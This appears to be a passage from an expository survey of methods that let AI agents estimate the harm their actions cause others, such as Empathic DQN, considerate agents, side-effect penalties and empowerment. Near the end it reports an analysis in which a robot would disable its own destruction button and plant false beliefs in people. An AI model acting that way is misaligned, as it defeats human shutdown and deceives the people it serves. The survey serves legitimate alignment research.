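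Stronger assumptions narrow the range. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds by the exponential rule, much like the shop and the neighbour. They assume the follower's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, as Sun and colleagues did for drivers.

Suppose the software has measured the noise in each room. It is 1 at the front and 4 at the rear when the lorries use the lane, and 2 at the front and 1 at the rear when they use the road. Let w be the weight on noise and d how much better the rear room is apart from noise. From the neighbour's odds, the software infers a gap of 2 in favour of the front room in the first case and the rear room in the second, so 3w − d = 2 and w + d = 2, which gives w = 1 and d = 1. He hears a noise of 1 where he sleeps in either case, but under R he sleeps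 in the rear room, which is otherwise better by 1, so the software concludes that R makes him better off by 1.

That is correct in game 1 and wrong by 10 in game 2. The shaking is the same in both rooms, so it cancels out of both equations, and the software couldn't learn a weight for it even with a vibration sensor in each bedroom. The merging car has the same limitation. It can learn how much a driver minds losing speed, because braking changes her speed. But if she resents being cut off just as much whether or not she brakes, the car can't learn from her response how strong that resentment is.

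*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also assumes noisy choices and weighted features. If the players explore too few of their options, many different payoffs fit the equations, and the method returns a set that is likely to contain all of them.

A leader can sometimes do better by experimenting. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a leader may never learn enough to choose well by watching a follower respond to one fixed strategy, even with unlimited data. In their method, the leader varies its strategy to provoke informative responses, and the gap between its own reward and the best it could achieve then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. But the leader only has to predict the follower's responses to reduce that gap, and the shaking never changes those responses. The method could therefore succeed completely for the shop without the shop learning which game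 the neighbour is in.

If the game were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, the shop could read the neighbour's loss directly from its own payoffs, because shaking that harmed him by 10 would have to benefit the shop by 10. Barbara and colleagues treat this case separately, for observers who know neither player's payoffs, and find the same data requirements. But the assumption defeats the purpose of a cost-benefit gate, because benefit and cost would always be equal and an unweighted gate would never let anything through. It is also false of the lorries, since the shop gains nothing from shaking a house.

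Before an agent tries something new, it also needs to know how another agent will act in conditions where nobody has watched it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and the resulting utility, and that the agent knows what its decisions lead to in familiar conditions. In their example, a medical program has learned to choose between two treatments, and doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The program's past behaviour is consistent with two causal models that favour opposite treatments for these patients. In other cases the data do rule out some of the agent's choices. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, past behaviour does not rule out any of its choices.

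Bellot and colleagues also derive bounds on how much harm the agent believes its decisions cause, using the counterfactual notion of harm. Richens and colleagues' disease example shows how such bounds arise. In it, 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. Given only these rates, the share of patients who die of the treatment but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Both treatments in the example fall within that range.

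These bounds are of limited use to the shop because they require a record of the utility, which the neighbour's behaviour does not reveal. Bellot and colleagues consider replacing the true utility with an observed quantity correlated with it. This widens their bounds on the agent's choices, and if nothing is known about the correlation, the bounds become uninformative.

### Letting the neighbour pay

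The neighbour behaves differently in the two games once he can influence where the lorries unload. Suppose he can pay the shop to keep them in the lane, and one unit of payoff is worth €1 to him. In game 2 he would pay up to €9, because paying that much leaves him with 3 − 9 = −6, the same as doing nothing. In game 1 he would pay nothing, since he prefers the lorries on the road. To decide whether to pay, he has to compare the two rows, which he never had to do when choosing a bedroom.

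If the shop won't negotiate, the neighbour may still be able to spend money to protect himself, for example by putting rubber mounts under his house to reduce the shaking. Economists call this defensive spending and have studied it mainly in connection with pollution, where people buy things like water filters. How much the shaking harms him then depends partly on whether he buys the mounts, so part of the harm moves out of the nonstrategic component and begins to affect his choices.

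How much he spends depends on what is for sale. The table shows his loss from the shaking alone, which is 10 if he does nothing about it.

| Protection available | What he spends | His loss, including spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Stops all the shaking for 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Stops all the shaking for 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Removes 6 of the 10 for 3 | 3 | 7 |

His loss is at least what he spends on protection and, where he can buy complete protection, at most the price of it. The economist Timothy Bartik worked out the general argument in 1988 for changes in pollution too large to treat as marginal. When pollution rises, a household could pay to restore its own surroundings, so its loss can't exceed the cost of doing that. It may prefer to spend less and put up with some of the pollution, and then its spending understates the loss. When pollution falls, the household could keep its surroundings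 as they were and spend less on protection, so it gains at least the money it would save.

The upper bound is especially useful to an acting agent because the agent can find it without knowing anyone's preferences. The shop can find out the price of rubber mounts without knowing how well the neighbour sleeps. If complete protection costs 12 and using the road is worth 15 to the shop, an unweighted gate can allow R. The neighbour will still bear the loss unless the shop pays for the mounts.

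Actual spending sets a lower limit on the loss only if the protection does nothing else that the buyer values. Triple glazing keeps out noise but also cuts heating bills, so someone may spend more on it than they lose from the noise. People must also know about the harm and have a way to reduce it. In the first two rows of the table, a man spends nothing and loses 10. A shop that looked only at his spending would conclude that the lorries did him no harm. The upper limit fails if the protection leaves part of the harm in place. Mounts can stop the walls from shaking, but if the lorries also fill the house with exhaust fumes, the man may lose more than the price of the mounts.

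## A robot sharing a room with a cat: using one's own values as a stand-in

When lorries shook the whole house, the neighbour's choice of bedroom did not show how much he suffered. Software that had lost reward while running a machine in a shaking building could at least have used that loss as a starting estimate. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) proposed a method of this kind, Empathic DQN, which estimates another agent's loss from how much the acting agent would value being in the other's position.

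Empathic DQN is meant for robots whose designers forget something. A cleaning robot rewarded only for clean floors has no reason to steer around a cat, and no designer can list in advance everything in a home that a robot might hurt. But a robot that loses reward when it falls or collides has already learned that falls and collisions are bad for itself, and Empathic DQN uses what it has learned to estimate what would be bad for the cat.

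### Swapping places

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. Empathic DQN trains two of these networks, the first of which, Q, learns the robot's own values in the ordinary way. The second, Q_emp, also takes the cat into account, and the robot picks the action with the highest Q_emp.

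After each step, the program looks up where the cat is and constructs a situation in which the robot and the cat have changed places. It then calculates a target for each network:

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

y_emp = βy + (1 − β) γ max Q̂(s′_emp, a′)

- r is the reward the robot has just received, and γ is the discount factor.
- s′ is the robot's new situation, and s′_emp is the same scene with the places swapped.
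- Q̂ is a copy of Q that the program refreshes only every 10,000 steps, which keeps training stable.
- max means that the program takes the value of the best next action, a′.
- β is the selfishness weight. At 1 the robot is an ordinary DQN, and at 0 it counts only the value of the cat's position.

Suppose the robot can pass behind the cat or cut in front of it. Passing behind is worth 60 to the robot and leaves the cat in a position that would be worth 50 to the robot, after discounting. Cutting in front is worth 65 and leaves the cat in a position worth 10. With β = 0.5, the targets are 55 and 37.5, so the robot passes behind. With β = 0.9, they are 59 and 59.5, so it cuts in front. This is a cost-benefit gate that compares the robot's gain of 5 with the cat's estimated loss of 40, after multiplying that loss by (1 − β)/β. The multiplier is 1 when β is 0.5 and 1/9 when β is 0.9.

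Both figures come from the same network, so they are in the same unit. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) assumes that agents already have each other's utility functions, but the agents still need a shared system of values to compare them. Empathic DQN avoids that problem only because it uses the robot's own values to measure the cat's losses.

The formula includes the robot's immediate reward but not what the cat feels during the same step, so it ignores any pain that passes without leaving the cat in a worse position. It also uses the value of the best next action, which assumes that the cat will act as skilfully as the robot would in its place, so it underestimates the danger to a clumsier animal.

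The technique of running one's own network from another agent's position goes back to self-other modelling. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) used it to guess other players' goals. In one of the paper's games, each player has a secret colour, and both earn more by collecting coins of either player's colour and leaving the rest. The agent's network chooses moves based on a position and a goal. To guess the other player's goal, the agent gives the network that player's position and adjusts the goal until the network would probably have made the move the player just made. Across three games, each with three to five possible goals, the agents settled on the right goal before the end in about 60–80% of episodes.

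Self-other modelling therefore requires observations of the other agent's behaviour, whereas Empathic DQN requires only its position. Self-other modelling also doesn't make an agent considerate. For example, in a competitive game where only one player could gather the items for its recipe, agents that used it won 75–80% of the time against agents that didn't. In Empathic DQN, consideration comes entirely from the fixed weight β. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) uses a similar fixed weight between 0 and 1.

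### The cat and the batteries

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated room divided into squares. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps, and the cat moves at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat harms the robot, the episode ends. If the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves the room.

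The researchers trained robots with different selfishness weights, plus an ordinary DQN that lost 100 each time it harmed the cat. They ran each version five times. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived fewer steps on average. The cat is the only danger in the room, so a robot that gets rid of it is safe for the rest of the episode. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming it. The penalty of 100 also reduced harm, but only because the designers already knew which harm to penalise.

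In the second experiment, the robot shares nine batteries with a human who moves at random. The first battery each collects is worth 1.0, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. The total value is 5.4 if one of them takes all nine and 7.4 if they split them five and four. The network's input includes how many batteries each has collected, so swapping places also swaps the counts. A robot with five batteries would get 0.5 from a sixth, but if it swapped places with a human who had one, it would get 0.9 from the next.

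Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller reward divided by the total reward, which gives 1 for an equal split. Equality was highest at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at β = 0.25 it took fewer than the human did.

Both experiments are designed so that the robot's own values are a suitable stand-in for those of the affected agent. A collision takes either the robot or the cat out of the episode, and the human values batteries exactly as the robot does. The results therefore don't show whether the robot can estimate how much an agent unlike itself would lose.

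The robot also had information that a real one would often lack. It saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, yet the program constructed the view from the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that this "requires omniscience". They coded the swap by hand, and the algorithm accounts for only the nearest other agent. To handle several agents, they suggest averaging the estimated values or using the lowest.

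### Later versions

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*, object that Empathic DQN assumes the two agents have similar tasks. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and feel, but their program has no model of beliefs. Instead, their agent learns 30 value functions for randomly generated rewards and applies them to the other's position, an early case of averaging over many possible goals. An action's effect on the other is the average of

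Qᵢ(other's situation, action) − Qᵢ(other's situation, no action)

The baseline is therefore doing nothing for one step. Unlike the courteous car's formula, this one can also reward the agent for making someone better off. A separate penalty for drops in the agent's own 30 values discourages it from damaging things even when nobody else is around.

The experiments are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In six grid layouts, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no reward for saving vats or people. It can smash the vats next to it, and if it walks into one, it is stuck until the episode ends, so it can learn from its own experience how much reward it loses by being trapped.

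Tong and colleagues measured how many vats remained whole and how many people the agent rescued over the last 100 training episodes. In the four layouts with a trapped person, the agent made the rescue at least 99.5% of the time. A version that kept the damage penalty but lacked the term for the other's position did so at most 0.3% of the time. In a simple layout with no one to rescue, removing the damage penalty from the full method cut the share of vats left whole from 99.2% to 0.7%. Empathic DQN, which they trained for comparison, rescued people close to its shortest route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

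This is good evidence that random goals can capture the loss of being trapped, which is bad for almost anyone. But the agent could see the whole grid and could get stuck itself, so the tests don't cover harms that only the other agent can suffer.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) distinguishes estimating the reward another agent has just received from estimating the value of that agent's current position. Each agent in the paper learns to predict its own reward from events such as eating an apple, then applies the same model to what happens to the others. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions but not their rewards.

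In one of the games Mohamed and colleagues used, five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing. The researchers penalized some agents for earning more or less than the others, and compared those that estimated the others' rewards with those that saw the true ones.

| Agents in the river game | Apples eaten by the group | Apples eaten by the worst-off agent |
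|---|---|---|
| No concern for others | 248 | 5 |
| Penalty, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Penalty, estimated rewards and position values | 1,353 | 252 |

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that agents using estimated rewards did better than agents given the true ones because they also considered what each position was worth, though they haven't tested this directly. Judged only by past rewards, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though new apples are about to grow near the cleaner. In a harvesting game where the reward estimates were weaker, agents with the true rewards achieved the highest total, though almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

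When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 area around it, the estimated rewards still correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true ones in the river game. Yet agents without memory that used both the estimated rewards and the estimated position values ate no apples. The position values caused this failure, since adding them to agents that saw the true rewards also cut their total from 573 to zero. An agent can recognise an apple wherever someone eats it, but it may badly misjudge a position it has never been in. This is a serious concern for Empathic DQN, because its estimate of the cat's loss consists entirely of a position value.

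### When the other agent values something else

Using one's own values should work best for harms that both agents can suffer. The delivery van's software could recognise that blocking a driveway delays somebody, because the van is delayed when something blocks its own way. But the van never has to catch a train, so its software could not use its own values to estimate the harm of making somebody miss one. Bussmann and colleagues give other examples of values that differ between agents. Plugging into a wall socket may be rewarding for a robot but not for a cat, and two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting.

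Suppose a cleaning robot gains 3 by cleaning wherever the cat is, and an unweighted gate determines whether it may do so. The robot values a place by the socket at 8 more than bare floor, and a sunny cushion at no more than bare floor. The cat values the cushion at 8 more than bare floor and doesn't care about the socket.

| Effect on the cat | Estimated loss | True loss | Gate's decision | Correct decision |
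|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls off a high shelf | 50 | 50 | Stop | Stop |
| Has to leave the socket | 8 | 0 | Stop | Clean |
| Has to leave the cushion | 0 | 8 | Clean | Stop |

The error at the socket makes the robot clean less, while the error at the cushion harms the cat. Giving more weight to the cat's estimated losses can't prevent the second error, because the robot estimates the loss of the cushion as zero. More training won't help either, since it only improves the robot's estimates of its own values. Bussmann and colleagues suggest a variant that counts only negative rewards, which could remove the false loss at the socket but would still miss the loss of the cushion.

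Mohamed and colleagues tried a milder mismatch by making apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents. The other agents estimated the value of those apples at half the true figure. This did no visible harm, but even agents that saw the true rewards let the two eat only about as many apples as everyone else. Since no agent acted on the difference, the experiment couldn't show how much harm missing it could do. Mohamed and colleagues leave that question open, and say their method can't handle agents whose rewards come from entirely different events.

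Bussmann and colleagues propose Empathic DQN as a prior, or first guess, for when a robot meets a new kind of agent. The robot would then use inverse reinforcement learning to improve the estimate as it observes more behaviour. Mohamed and colleagues suggest much the same combination. This should work well in the cushion example, because the robot can correct both errors if it sees that the cat keeps returning to the cushion and never lies by the socket when both spots are free.

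But watching can't correct the first guess about a harm that is the same wherever the affected agent goes, like the shaking from the lorries. Suppose the robot's motor makes a high-pitched whine that is equally loud throughout the room, and the robot has no microphone. The robot's first guess at the cat's loss is zero, and that guess never changes. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when it suffers a large loss. A cat that yowls every time the motor starts would be sending such a signal, but this robot couldn't hear it.

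## A shared workshop with one key: allowing for many possible goals and counting lost options

A robot that measures other agents' losses by its own values assumes they want what it wants, so it misjudges those losses whenever they want something else. It can instead list several things they might want, give each a probability, and work out how much they would lose from its action in each case.

Suppose a workshop has a single key, which normally hangs on a hook near the entrance. A robot has used the key and is about to leave with it. The robot doesn't know who will use the workshop next or what they will want to make. It would lose 2.5 by taking the key back to the hook. The next user will need the key with probability 0.3, in which case the workshop is worth 10 to them with the key and 2 without it. Otherwise the workshop is worth 5 to them either way.

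In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for situations like this. They assume that the acting agent finishes its task first and that the others then act according to fixed policies. The acting agent has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). These may belong to different people, or they may be different guesses about one person. When the agent finishes, its last reward includes an extra term:

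last reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F

The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent counts its own reward and the prospects of the others. F combines those prospects in one of three ways, where s₀ is the situation at the start and s′ is the situation the agent leaves behind:

- expected value: F = Σ P(V) × V(s′)
- worst case: F = the lowest V(s′) among all V with a probability above zero
- no worse than before: F = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

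Let both weights and γ be 1. The expected value for the next user is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 if the robot returns the key and 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 if it doesn't. The expected loss of 2.4 is less than 2.5, so a robot that uses expected value keeps the key. The worst-case value falls from 5 to 2, a loss of 3, so a robot that uses the worst case returns it.

Suppose the robot could also hang the key beside the workbench. It would lose 2.7 by doing so, and the workshop would then be worth 12 to a user who needs the key.

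| | Keep the key | Return it to the hook | Hang it by the workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the robot | 0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Value to a user who needs the key | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Value to a user who doesn't | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value, less the robot's cost | 4.1 | 4.0 | **4.4** |
| Worst case, less the robot's cost | 2.0 | **2.5** | 2.3 |
| No worse than before, less the robot's cost | **4.1** | 4.0 | 3.8 |

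With the same probabilities and values, each rule now leads to a different action. The expected-value rule gives the robot credit for making someone better off, so it favours the workbench. The no-worse-than-before rule gives no such credit, much like the zero in the courteous car's formula. Under that rule, the robot weighs only the expected loss of 2.4 against its own trouble.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found a similar difference between the rules in a simulated room with six agents who all wanted to play with the same doll. The acting agent played first and then chose where to leave the doll. Under the expected-value rule, it left the doll close to the majority. Under the worst-case rule, it left the doll where the furthest agent would have the shortest distance to go. Under the no-worse-than-before rule, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have made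 things worse for one of the six.

The worst-case rule compares levels of value rather than losses, a weakness this experiment doesn't show. If the workshop were worth only 1 to a user who doesn't need the key, the lowest value would be 1 whatever the robot did, and the robot would keep the key even though somebody who needs it would lose 8. Even adding a constant to one person's utilities can change who counts as worst off. A designer who wants to guard against the largest loss should therefore take the minimum of the changes in value, not of the values themselves.

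### The weight on other people's prospects

In another of the paper's simulations, agents collect wood and tools and take them to a factory to make a box. They need a key to enter the factory, and there is only one. When the weight α₂ was zero, the acting agent left with the key, so the next agent could not make a box. When α₂ was above zero, the acting agent returned the key before leaving. At higher weights, it also carried materials to the factory for the next agent, but it lost more reward by doing this than the next agent gained, so their average reward fell.

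An earlier version of the paper, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also let both agents work at the same time.

| Weight on the other agent's reward | Acting agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent loses 1 by returning the key but spares the other agent a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the other agent's losses a weight of just over 1/90. If the weight is above 1, it also waits and lets the other agent go first, which moves a loss of 8 from the other agent to itself without changing the total. When a small effort prevents a large loss, almost any positive weight produces the right action, and the estimate doesn't need to be exact.

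Giving each person's losses a separate weight can leave someone else worse off. In one simulation, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to the second agent, who loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. When the acting agent gave the second agent's losses a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. When it gave them a weight of 10, it built a fence at a loss of 50, and the third agent had to take the longer path too. At that weight, a single trespass by the third agent would count as a loss of 200, so the fence was worth building.

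In nearly all the experiments with value functions, the acting agent knew exactly what the next agent wanted, and in the doll experiment it considered only a handful of possibilities. The tests therefore show how an agent uses a distribution over other people's values, but they don't show whether it can obtain a good one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining one through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and they acknowledge that a wrong distribution could make the agent harmful. Observation is limited here, as it was with the neighbour and the lorries, because the next user never chooses whether the key is on its hook.

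The extra term can also give the agent a reason never to finish. If the agent will leave others worse off and is penalized for this only on its last step, it gains by delaying that step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem disappears under the expected-value rule if later rewards count in full, the agent loses some reward on every step, and some policy is certain to finish.

### Measuring one's own lost options

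Two older methods score an action by its effect on the acting agent's own ability to pursue other goals, so they don't need a list of other people's values. Both address side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room because nobody told it not to.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the one for its task. For each of them, the agent learns Q-values Qᵢ(s, a), like those the cleaning robot learned for its own task. The agent pays for any change in these figures:

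penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 4, 3 and 3 to it if it does nothing. Breaking a vase would reduce the last value to zero. The penalty is 3, or 0.3 after division by 10. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the robot loses about 0.2 from its task reward.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything anybody wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the gridworld where they varied the number. They attribute this to correlations between the values of different goals, since an action that closes off many possibilities makes most goals harder to reach. The method penalises gains as well as losses in ability, because otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off without being penalised for the extra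 ability it kept.

λ has to be chosen carefully, because finishing the task in these gridworlds ends every auxiliary goal, and an agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation, which gives statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

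Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to do whatever task might come next. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the environment, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. A task is worth γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach the goal, and nothing if the agent can't reach it.

On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. If a human is about to eat some food, eating it would make every future task involving it impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with a copy that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent would need n steps to reach the goal and the copy would need m, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger number. If the human eats the food under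 the default policy, the copy can never complete a task that requires it, so that task is worth zero whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to interfere. In their gridworld tests, agents with this baseline avoided both side effects and interference, while agents without it interfered.

The two methods use different baselines, and each has a drawback. Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with one in which it has done nothing since the start. Turner and colleagues object that an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might then collect the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have been destroyed by default. They instead compare acting with doing nothing for a single step. Krakovna and colleagues reply with the example of a robot that opens the door to go to the shops. Wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door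 behind it, but once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the robot has no reason to shut the door. The courteous car had the same problem when its baseline moved along with it.

Either method may measure what somebody else loses when the damage affects everyone alike, though neither is designed to. A kitchen experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrates this. One agent cooked, and another used the kitchen afterwards. The table shows how many extra steps the second agent needed, depending on what the first took into account. The future-task version here had no default policy for comparison.

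| What the acting agent could do | Nothing but its own task | Its own future tasks | The next cook's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fridge open and spoil the food | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Leave traces of peanut, with an allergic cook coming next | Cannot finish | Cannot finish | 0 |
| Put the salt on a high shelf, with a shorter cook coming next | Cannot finish | 1 | 0 |
| Preheat the oven | 0 | 2 saved | 2 saved |

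In the salt scenario, the agent that considered only its own task didn't put the salt back at all. An agent that looks after its own future tasks shuts the fridge, because it would need the food too. But after using peanuts, it only wipes down the kitchen, because it has no allergy, even though the next cook does and needs the kitchen disinfected.

Krakovna and colleagues' method also handles possession poorly, because the future task starts from wherever the current one ended. A robot that still has the workshop key at that point can open the door at any time, so keeping the key hardly affects its own options, while everybody else is locked out. The agent's own options are therefore a reasonable guide to breakage and pollution but a poor guide to taking things that only one agent can have at a time.

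### Counting the options of the affected agent

The acting agent could count the other agent's options directly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did this in a building where five other agents might later want to collect a package, each with access to different rooms. The acting agent had to leave the mail-room key in one of three places. When it gave the others' options a weight of 1, it chose the nearest place, which two of them could reach. At 5 it chose a place four could reach, and at 25 it walked to the furthest place, which all five could reach. It needed to know which rooms the others could enter, but not how much they wanted their packages.

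Empowerment is a more general measure of this kind, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions A and the state S′ that results, where mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a deterministic world, the action determines the next state, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) is largest when the agent reaches every available state equally often, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. If a woman in the workshop can get to 16 different states, her empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If a robot parks a trolley in her way and leaves her only 4, her empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.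 She has lost two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no choices.

Empowerment is above zero only if a person's actions can affect the outcome. If the workshop ended up in one of 16 states at random, regardless of what the woman did, her empowerment would be zero.

Bits are a poor measure of imposed cost, though. Suppose the woman wants to reach exactly one of the 16 states, and each is equally likely to be her goal. Cutting her options from 16 to 4 removes two bits and lowers her chance of reaching her goal by 3/4. Cutting them from 4 to 1 also removes two bits but lowers her chance by only 3/16. If the robot knew that her goal was among the remaining 4, it could put the trolley's imposed cost at zero. Bits also have no fixed conversion to the acting agent's own reward, so a cost-benefit gate can't use them without a further assumption.

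### From options to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) provides a mathematical link between options and reward. It uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information computed from the actions a person tends to take instead of from the best possible mixture of actions. This is easier to estimate from observations, but someone who always does the same thing in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, even if they were free to act differently, because actions that never vary carry no information.

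The link holds if people choose by the exponential rule, if their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and if every state remains reachable in the long run. For a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment E then satisfies

√E ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β measures how consistently people choose and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum reward, averaged over everything people might want. For estimating harm, the inequality points the wrong way. A drop in empowerment lowers the guaranteed minimum, but the person's reward may not have dropped at all. The paper's own example is a couple who have a child and can then go to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that protected their options would get in the way of something they want.

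The approach worked well in simulation as a way of helping. The paper's assistant and a program trained to imitate human players played Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the pair earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer its partner's reward function. In two other kitchens, the pair earned 72 and 8.4, compared with 59 and 6.0 when the assistant acted at random. But the assistant had to observe its partner's actions, no real people took part, and there was only one partner to help.

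*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler count used by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques. Their assistant maximises the number of choices open to another agent, which it can calculate from that agent's states without observing any actions.

### When helping one person costs another

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves someone else. They define the bystander's loss as her effective empowerment under a reference assistant that acts at random, minus her effective empowerment under the trained assistant, summed over an episode.

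The experiment used 400 generated layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to goals that kept reappearing in new places, and the assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
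|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze her because it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for her movements. Since the same ability to freeze her had opposite effects under the two objectives, nobody could have predicted her loss from the layout alone.

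The percentages also depend on what the trained assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. Yang and colleagues count this as a loss because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let her out. If they had compared the trained assistant with one that does nothing, the same behaviour would not have counted as a loss.

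Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight, raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which is difficult when many strangers are around.

A plain sum allows large losses for one person as long as others gain more. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace both the measure and the sum. They define a person's power as

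power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they had it, given their limited rationality and what others are likely to do. With k goals that the person can reach for certain, this is log₂ k, so the woman in the workshop again has 4 bits without the trolley and 2 bits with it. Setting ζ to 2 penalises unreliable options. Two certain goals give 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two goals, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

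To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham convert each person's power back into an effective number of options, X, and have the robot keep the sum of 1/X small. Suppose parking the trolley would reduce one woman's options from 16 to 4 but raise a colleague's from 2 to 4. A robot that adds up bits would not park it, since the total would fall from 5 to 4. Under their rule, the robot parks the trolley because the sum falls from 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625 to 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The rule also protects people's last choice, since going from two options to one adds 1/2 to the sum, and no gain to any one person who already has two options can make up for that. The designer builds these judgements about fairness into the formula, and observing the two women could not confirm them.

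A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would instead offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, because people with limited rationality make more mistakes when choosing from a longer list. With β and ζ both at 2, that is roughly six.

They tested the approach on a single human stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, the experiment could not test the rule for aggregating across people. They also analyzed other situations and found less welcome incentives. A robot that considers itself useful might disable the button that destroys it, because people would have less power without the robot. It might also give people false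 beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals.

### Losses that leave no physical trace

False beliefs can do harm even when every option remains open. Suppose the robot in the workshop returns the key but hangs it on a spare hook around the corner. The next user can still reach everything they could reach before, so a count of their options shows no loss. But they look at the usual hook, conclude that the key is gone and go home, so they lose 8, the same as if the robot had kept it.

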